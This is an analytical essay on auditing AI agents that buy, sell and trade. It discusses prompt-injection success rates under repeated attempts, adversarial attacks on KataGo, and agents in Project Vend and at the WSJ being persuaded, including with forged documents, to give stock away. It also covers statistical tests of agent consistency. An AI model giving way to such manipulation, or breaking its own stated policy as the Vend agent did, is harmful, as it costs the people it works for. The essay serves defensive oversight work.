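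The three tests differ, so the table is not a ranking of all the models. In every row, repetition helps the attacker a great deal, but less than the formula predicts. Such a gap appears when some cases are easier to attack than others. Suppose an average of 5% of attempts succeed across 20 tasks. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success on every task, ten attempts per task will break about 40% of the tasks. If the attack always works on one task and never on the other 19, ten attempts per task will still break only 5%.

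Opus 4.5 seems to lie between these extremes. Its three figures fit a simple model in which it always resists in 37% of cases and has a 7.5% chance of failing on each attempt in the rest. That gives attack success rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63% after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Other mixtures could also fit, but the figure at 100 attempts shows that the odds cannot have been the same in every case.

On this reading, the agent's firm resistance in some cases protects it from a persistent attacker. In the other cases, more than nine in ten attempts fail by chance, but an attacker who can make 100 will almost certainly succeed.

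However, these tests do not cleanly separate noise from wording dependence. According to TechFeed, the test behind the 15-attempt figures uses 28 scenarios and 1,130 different attacks. If each attempt uses different text, an agent with no randomness could produce the same pattern by always resisting most texts and always failing on a few. An auditor could tell the two apart by resending each successful text unchanged at least twenty times.

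Real attackers also learn from their failures. If each attempt improves on the one before, success could rise faster than the formula predicts.

How often attacks succeed depends on the kind of task as much as on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when the same model operated a screen, attacks eventually succeeded 78.6% of the time. Additional safeguards reduced that figure to 57.1%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2%.

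Few developers publish enough data for these comparisons. VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection results for Opus 4.8 at several attempt counts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 and Google published none for its Gemini 3 models. The low figures for Opus 5 come from the company that sells it, though TechFeed says Anthropic developed the test with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes that test AI.

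### A Go champion with a fixed flaw

The clearest case of an exploitable weakness in a strong AI system comes from the board game Go. Starting in 2022, a team including Adam Gleave trained a program to beat KataGo, a free Go program that plays far better than any human. Their program learned by playing KataGo repeatedly, and eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

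Amateur players could beat the attacking program at Go, but it beat KataGo by leading it into positions that KataGo misjudged. Typically, KataGo treated a large ring-shaped group of its own stones as safe until it was too late to save the group. The method also worked against other leading Go programs, and a strong amateur learned to use it without a computer's help.

This looks like the kind of flaw Casper's hypothesis describes, since it rarely matters in ordinary games but appears reliably when an opponent sets up the right position. It also shows why average performance is a poor measure of exploitability. KataGo had played millions of games against itself without correcting the error, because it couldn't exploit the error as an opponent.

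In 2024, some of the same researchers tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the original attack, but new attackers trained against each defended program beat all three, mostly with variations on the original attack.

Go is an easier setting for a defender than commerce, because the rules are fixed and every result is clear. But the attackers needed a lot of practice against the program they wanted to beat. A supplier who can rent the model behind a firm's purchasing agent can get similar practice on his own copy, where failed attempts cost little and the firm never sees them.

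### A shop that gave away its stock

Controlled trials don't show what happens when people deal with an agent in their own way and for their own reasons. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, began Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose what to stock, set prices and answered customers' messages. Over about a month, the shop's funds fell from roughly $1,000 to under $800.

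Staff messaged the AI agent and persuaded it to issue discount codes, and it gave some items away. It also offered employees a discount, even though they made up nearly all its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced that it would end the discounts, but it began offering them again within days. This repeated mistake suggests a steady tendency to say yes to customers, which anyone in the office could have exploited more than once.

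Other losses did not involve persuasion. The agent bought metal cubes after a customer asked for one, and sold them for less than it had paid. It also did not take up a $100 offer for a pack of soft drinks that it could have bought for $15. Missing that sale cost the shop money but was not exploitation, because no adversary profited from it.

In a second phase later that year, Anthropic used newer models, made the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price, and added another agent as its manager. The shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks. The manager had a limited effect because it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. The price checks seem to have helped more, presumably because they did not depend on either agent's willingness to refuse a request.

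Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* exploited a similar machine in their newsroom much more easily. They talked the agent into giving away its stock, including a games console, and it ended up more than $1,000 in the red. The company then installed a newer model and added a manager agent to supervise it. The journalists used forged documents to persuade the agents that the manager had lost its authority, and prices fell to zero again. These changes did not remove the weakness, although the journalists needed a new story to exploit it.

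These records give poor estimates of how exploitable the agents were. An agent that gave away ten items may have granted ten requests out of ten or ten out of a thousand, and people are more likely to report the successes. Anthropic's staff and the journalists were also trying to test the agent or amuse themselves, so they probably pushed harder than ordinary customers would. Because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures between phases, it is unclear how much each change contributed to the improvement.

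### Agents with real accounts

By 2026, agents were buying and selling real goods for people. Wang and colleagues describe one example, Anthropic's Project Deal, which ran for one week. The project examined how the choice of model affected the deals people got, but it included no adversaries instructed to exploit the agents.

The sums can be much larger in finance. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examines 26 systems that let language models trade options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. The paper cites a July 2026 announcement by the broker Robinhood that such trading was available to all its American customers. None of the 26 systems verified its inputs, and 13 could place orders with no limit on the possible loss. For example, an agent that sells someone the right to buy a share at $100, without owning the share, loses another dollar for every dollar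 the price rises above $100.

These findings show how much an attacker could make an agent lose, but not that anyone has done it. The paper recommends putting controls where orders leave the system, outside the model. A limit there would work whether a bad order came from a bias, a random slip or a forged news report. It would also be easier to test, because ordinary code can refuse every order above a fixed size.

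Records of commercial agents would be more informative if firms logged refused requests as well as accepted ones, and kept the full prompt behind each costly decision so an auditor could rerun it.

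## Checking a decision rule from behaviour

An auditor who has the full prompt behind a costly decision can run it again. If the agent is deterministic, meaning the same prompt always produces the same answer, one rerun shows her what it does in that situation. If the agent is noisy, she needs several reruns to estimate how often it gives each answer.

### How many calls noise adds

Suppose the paper firm's agent used to accept half of all offers at £103, and the auditor suspects that the rate has risen. By convention, she wants at most a 5% chance of reporting a change that didn't happen and at least an 80% chance of detecting one that did. To tell an old rate p₀ from a new rate p₁, she needs about

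n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

calls, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that match those two error rates.

| Old rate | New rate | Calls needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 47 |
| 50% | 60% | 194 |
| 50% | 55% | 783 |
| 50% | 51% | about 19,600 |

These figures apply only if she already knows the old rate exactly. If she has to measure both rates, for instance to compare two phrasings of an offer, she needs about 388 calls for each phrasing to tell 50% from 60%.

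Ruling out rare failures takes many test runs. If the agent fails each run with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. After 100 clean runs, the true failure rate could therefore still be about 3%. The auditor needs about 3,000 clean runs to lower that limit to one in a thousand.

If an agent's choices depend on wording, she has many more situations to test. Ten phrasings, two orders of suppliers and three price formats make 60 prompts. Testing a deterministic agent takes one call per prompt, or 60 in total, while testing a noisy one takes 194 calls per prompt, or 11,640 in total.

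If she can't make that many calls, the best way to divide them depends on the flaw she is looking for. Suppose 1% of phrasings make the agent overpay every time. With 600 calls, she has a 99.8% chance of finding such a phrasing if she tries 600 phrasings once each, but only a 10% chance if she tries ten phrasings 60 times each. With the first plan, however, she still has to rerun any prompt that led to an odd answer, in case the answer was a random error.

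### Variation at temperature zero

If the provider allows it, setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but some variation can remain. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. In double-precision arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ is 0 when calculated from left to right, because the computer rounds the 1 away, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests at a given moment can affect the order in which the hardware adds the numbers that make up each logit.

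The resulting differences are tiny and change the next token only when the top two candidates are almost tied. In long reasoning, though, one changed word can alter everything after it. An auditor who tests a hosted model at temperature zero should therefore repeat each prompt. Even 20 identical answers don't rule out, at 95% confidence, a different answer up to about 14% of the time.

She also has to test the agent at the setting the firm actually uses, because temperature zero hides how close a decision was.

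### Are stronger models' errors mostly noise?

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias, usually by sampling each question at least 30 times. It calls this share "incoherence", in a sense unrelated to Dutch books. For Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, the share rose as the models reasoned for longer. Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller share than small ones on easy questions but an equal or larger share on the hardest, although that trend was noisy. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the share doesn't measure how much error there is, since a model with almost no bias or variance can still have a high share. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, defended its findings but apologised for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog post and revised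 it. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that some questions have more answers that a long argument can make plausible, whichever model is arguing. For the multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues also changed the worked examples in the prompt between samples, so their "variance" includes some dependence on wording, which an adversary could exploit. *The Hot Mess of AI* gives an overseer reason to expect noise on hard tasks, but it doesn't show that stronger models are noisier overall.

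### A cycle without a cyclic preference

Even when the auditor knows an agent's choice rates exactly, she may not be able to tell what produces them. Suppose that for each decision, an agent picks one of three rankings of suppliers A, B and C at random.

| Order | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |

The agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Its majority choices form a cycle, even though its ranking at every moment is transitive.

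A trader can still pump it with the broker's three swaps (C for A, B for C and A for B) at £1 each. Each offer succeeds with probability 2/3, so each swap takes 1.5 offers on average and the whole cycle takes 4.5. He makes £3 per cycle, or 67p per offer, compared with £1 per offer from an agent whose preferences really are cyclic.

The usual remedy for noise, running the model many times for each offer and taking the majority answer, makes this worse. The agent will accept nearly every swap, and the trader will need only about three offers per cycle. The firm should instead have the agent rank the suppliers once and store the ranking. The trader could then sell the agent at most two swaps, from its worst supplier to its second-best and from there to its best.

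A different agent might have a fixed cyclic preference for A over B, B over C and C over A, but give the wrong answer a third of the time. Its choice rates would also be two-thirds for each pair. Separate questions about pairs can't distinguish the two agents, however many are asked. A majority vote would be harmful for both, but a firm would have to change different things to correct each one.

The auditor may be able to tell the two agents apart by asking about all three pairs in one conversation. If the first agent keeps the same order throughout the conversation, it will never contradict itself. If the second agent's slips are independent, its three answers will form a cycle in a third of conversations.

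### Two standards of transitivity

Researchers who study random choosers have to decide what transitivity means for them. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, use two definitions. Write P(A,B) for the probability that the agent chooses A over B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that

if P(A,B) ≥ ½ and P(B,C) ≥ ½, then P(A,C) ≥ ½

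so the majority choices must not form a cycle. The agent that switches between three orders fails, because it chooses A over C only a third of the time.

The mixture model requires only that the agent could be drawing a transitive order at random each time. For any three options, this implies

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1

A single order can satisfy at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so their probabilities can't add up to more than two in any mixture of orders. The inequality above is the same condition rearranged. The switching agent's probabilities add up to exactly two, so it only just passes. If it made each of these choices 70% of the time, the auditor would know that its ranking was sometimes cyclic.

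*Revealed Stochastic Preference* (Stoye, 2019) gives a short proof of the general principle. Choice probabilities fit a mixture of rational types if and only if, for every list of choices, the probabilities add up to no more than the largest number of choices on that list that a single rational type would make. With up to five options, the inequalities for triples are enough to test choices between pairs. With more options, working out the full set of inequalities in general takes too much computation, which is a problem for an auditor whose agent deals with thirty suppliers.

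An agent can also pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose it chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 60% of the time. Its majority choices are transitive. But if it drew a transitive order each time, at least 80% of its draws would rank A above B and B above C, so it would choose A over C at least 80% of the time, not 60%.

People sometimes behave like the switching agent. In data from two experiments with 26 subjects in total, Ok and Tserenjigmid found four whose choices violated weak stochastic transitivity but still fitted a random utility model, in which each option's value varies from one choice to the next.

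Neither test measures how much a trader could take from an agent, and nor does Ok and Tserenjigmid's ranking. An agent that draws from all six possible orders with equal probability passes both tests, but a trader would still need only six offers on average, compared with 4.5, to lead it round the cycle.

### Ten Llama models

Song and colleagues applied both tests to six versions of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Llama 3. Half were base models and half had further training for chat or instructions. The models chose between simple gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of winning 5.00 and an 8/24 chance of winning 4.75. The gambles came from experiments on people and were grouped into five sets of five. The tests used six question formats, both orders of presentation and ten random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random draws), for a total of 60,000 choices.

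For each combination of model, gamble set and format, Song and colleagues tested whether each definition of transitivity fitted the answers better than an unrestricted model that allows cycles. They found substantial evidence against transitivity in 11 of 600 comparisons. Llama 3 8B Instruct accounted for seven of these, and none came from a base model. Six of the 11 came from the format that gave the chances as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prizes.

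Ten of the 11 failures were of the mixture model, and one was of weak stochastic transitivity. A trader looking for cycles in the models' majority choices would therefore have found strong evidence of only one.

The results are weaker evidence of consistent preferences than they seem. Song and colleagues combined the answers from both orders of presentation, so a model that always picked the first option would pass, as it would in Ajayi and colleagues' test. The mixture model would also fit that model's answers very well, as it did for the base models. The models had to answer with a single token because some base models had produced unusable text, so it is quite possible that some of them were responding to position or choosing almost at random.

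The samples were also small, with 20 answers per pair in each comparison. An agent with a true rate of 50% can easily choose an option anywhere from 6 to 14 times out of 20. The paper's list of ten seeds contains one number twice, so one run in ten may be a copy of another. Lim and Strzalecki (2026) warn in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* that a test with only a few repetitions can reject a rational agent or pass an irrational one, because axioms about choice probabilities describe long-run rates.

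### Questions that an agent can fail

The choice of questions matters as well as their number. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if an experimenter draws pairs of gambles at random, with prizes from a continuous range, then with probability one some expected-utility maximiser will fit the answers, whatever they are. They examined human choices collected in roughly this way and found no violations of expected utility among 4,741 people. The data could reveal violations only under the added assumption that people prefer more money to less. Under that assumption, 2,035 people had faced questions that could reveal a violation, and 414 of them committed one.

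An auditor who generates gambles at random could therefore give any agent a clean report. She needs linked questions, where a consistent agent's answer to one limits how it can answer another. But noise can make a consistent agent appear to fail these questions.

Suppose an agent maximises expected value, with logit noise of scale £4. It can have £30 for certain or a 50% chance of £48. The certain £30 is worth £6 more on average, so the agent takes it 82% of the time. If both chances of winning are divided by four, the agent chooses between a 25% chance of £30 and a 12.5% chance of £48. The first is now worth only £1.50 more on average, so the agent takes it 59% of the time. The rate falls because the two options are closer in expected value, but the auditor might conclude that the agent puts a special value on certainty.

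Lim and Strzalecki show how to design questions that remove this confusion for agents with logit noise. For example, the auditor could offer these two choices:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | £30 for certain | 50% chance of £30, 25% chance of £48, otherwise nothing |
| Question 2 | 50% chance of £30, otherwise nothing | 25% chance of £48, otherwise nothing |

In both questions the safer option is worth £3 more on average, so the noisy agent chooses it 68% of the time in each. If the agent's rates in the two questions differ by more than sampling error, logit noise does not explain its choices. She still has to ask each question hundreds of times to measure the difference.

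### Values and errors

Even if the auditor had unlimited calls and knew what the agent would do in every possible situation, she couldn't work out from its behaviour alone what it values and where it goes wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this for a program that tries to learn a person's values by watching what they do, but the argument applies to any agent.

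They describe an agent as a pair, a reward function R that scores its possible actions in each situation and a "planner" p that turns those scores into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour π = p(R), and many different pairs produce the same π. Here are four explanations of the agent that pays up to £105 for the offer at the top of its list:

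| What the agent values | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Cheap paper | Sensibly, except that it overrates the top offer by £5 |
| Expensive paper | Against its own values, with the same £5 error |
| Doing exactly what it does | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By a fixed rule that ignores values |

All four predict the same choice in every situation, so no further observation can rule any of them out.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that scientists' usual solution to this kind of problem, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the agent's behaviour, and the last two rows of the table contain little else. The first row also has to describe where values end and errors begin, so its program is likely to be longer. The second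 row's program is about as long as the first's, because it only reverses two signs.

This part of their argument is less rigorous than the proof, because a program's length depends on the programming language. They have to assume a "reasonable" language, and nobody has settled what that means. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what the agent values or how it plans, and that she can't derive these assumptions from its behaviour.

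The result matters less to the paper firm than to someone trying to learn a stranger's values. The firm already knows that it wants cheap paper, so it can call a purchase at £105 a mistake without asking what the agent was trying to do. The problem returns when the auditor has seen only part of the agent's behaviour and has to guess the rest. If the agent wants cheap paper but is misled by list position, she might expect it to stop overpaying once the prompt explains the error. If it values first place in the list itself, she might expect it to carry on. She can test that prediction, but not every prediction that depends on her explanation.

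### Estimating values and errors together

Researchers can make progress by stating their assumptions and checking whether the resulting explanation predicts new choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) did this with Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models played three games with a scripted partner whose rule they knew. In one, players contributed to a common fund; in another, they had to contribute enough to avoid a likely loss; and in the third, they drew on a shared stock that could collapse.

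Abels and colleagues assumed that an agent cares about its own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between them and the environment, in proportions to be estimated. They then allowed for five kinds of imperfect choice: noise that makes close decisions less reliable, discounting of later rounds, looking only one step ahead, a habit of repeating (or avoiding) the previous action, and occasional lapses in which the agent picks any action with equal probability. Their formula for the probability of action a is

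P(a) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)p_full(a) + ωp_one(a)] + ε/k

where ε is the lapse rate, ω is the probability of looking only one step ahead, and k is the number of available actions. The terms p_full and p_one are logit choice probabilities for an agent that considers all remaining rounds and one that considers only the current round.

Some of these quantities can affect behaviour in the same way. A small contribution to the fund could mean that the agent cares little about its partner, or that it does not look ahead to the benefits. Doubling all the agent's values has the same effect on a logit choice as halving its noise, so Abels and colleagues had to fix the scale of the values before they could estimate the noise.

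They also gave more initial weight to explanations in which the agent plans ahead and makes few errors. Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs an assumption of this type. Someone who began by expecting many errors might have drawn different conclusions about the models' values from the same choices.

With the models' values and errors estimated together, the formula predicted choices in new scenarios better than one that assumed optimal play. It also did better than one that took the values from the models' instructions and estimated only the errors. Estimates from one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming the model followed its instructions perfectly.

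An auditor who used only standard tests of preferences would have expected the models to be far more generous than they were in the games. When Abels and colleagues gave them simple one-off choices, all three models seemed to care about a partner's payoff roughly as much as their own. In the games, they gave it almost no weight. The difference remained in the final round, where planning ahead no longer matters.

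The values also seemed to change from game to game. Models told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.99 out of 1 in the game about avoiding a loss, but 0.42 in the game with the shared stock. Either the models' priorities really changed, or the formula missed something about how they chose in one of the games. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. They also used only one wording for each game and each set of instructions, so the wording could explain some of these differences.

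### The overseer and the adversary

An overseer and an adversary both learn about an agent by sampling its answers, but the adversary can stop as soon as he finds one profitable case. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to phrase an offer, and ten of them always make the agent accept an inflated price. An adversary who tries phrasings in random order will find one of the ten after about 91 attempts on average. An overseer who wants to be sure she has found all ten must try nearly all 1,000.

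Noise slows both of them, but here it slows the overseer more. If each of the ten phrasings works only 10% of the time, an adversary who picks phrasings at random makes his first sale after about 1,000 attempts, 11 times as many as before. The overseer now needs 29 calls per phrasing for a 95% chance of noticing one that works 10% of the time, so her total rises to 29,000 calls. The adversary also doesn't need to estimate success rates, because he is paid whenever an attempt succeeds.

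The failures that are hardest to measure can also be the most profitable to exploit. With logit noise of scale £2, the trader who charged for swapping equal contracts could make at most 56p per offer on average. But suppose the agent also lapses 2% of the time, and during a lapse is equally likely to accept or refuse. It then accepts at least 1% of offers, however high the fee, so a trader who asks for £1,000 makes at least £10 per offer on average. The overseer could run 300 tests without seeing a failure and still be unable to rule out this lapse rate.

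She could, however, limit the trader's gain from these lapses to about 5p per offer by adding a rule in ordinary code that blocks any fee above £5. She wouldn't have to measure the lapse rate first. She can also test the agent before any supplier deals with it. If the model has open weights and answers in one token, she can read the probability of acceptance from the logits in one call instead of hundreds.

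A stable bias is easier for both the overseer and the adversary to find, so much depends on which of them finds it first. If the agent's limit is somewhere between £100 and £116, either of them can locate it to the nearest pound with four well-chosen offers. The overseer can then correct the bias, for example by shuffling the list of suppliers before every decision, and what the adversary has learned about the effect of being listed first becomes useless.

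The overseer's early start helps less with a stable flaw that rarely shows in ordinary use, like KataGo's. To find such a flaw before an adversary does, she has to search for failures as he would, choosing each test based on the results of the last. But this search can't tell her how often the agent fails in ordinary use, so she needs a separate random sample of ordinary cases to estimate that.
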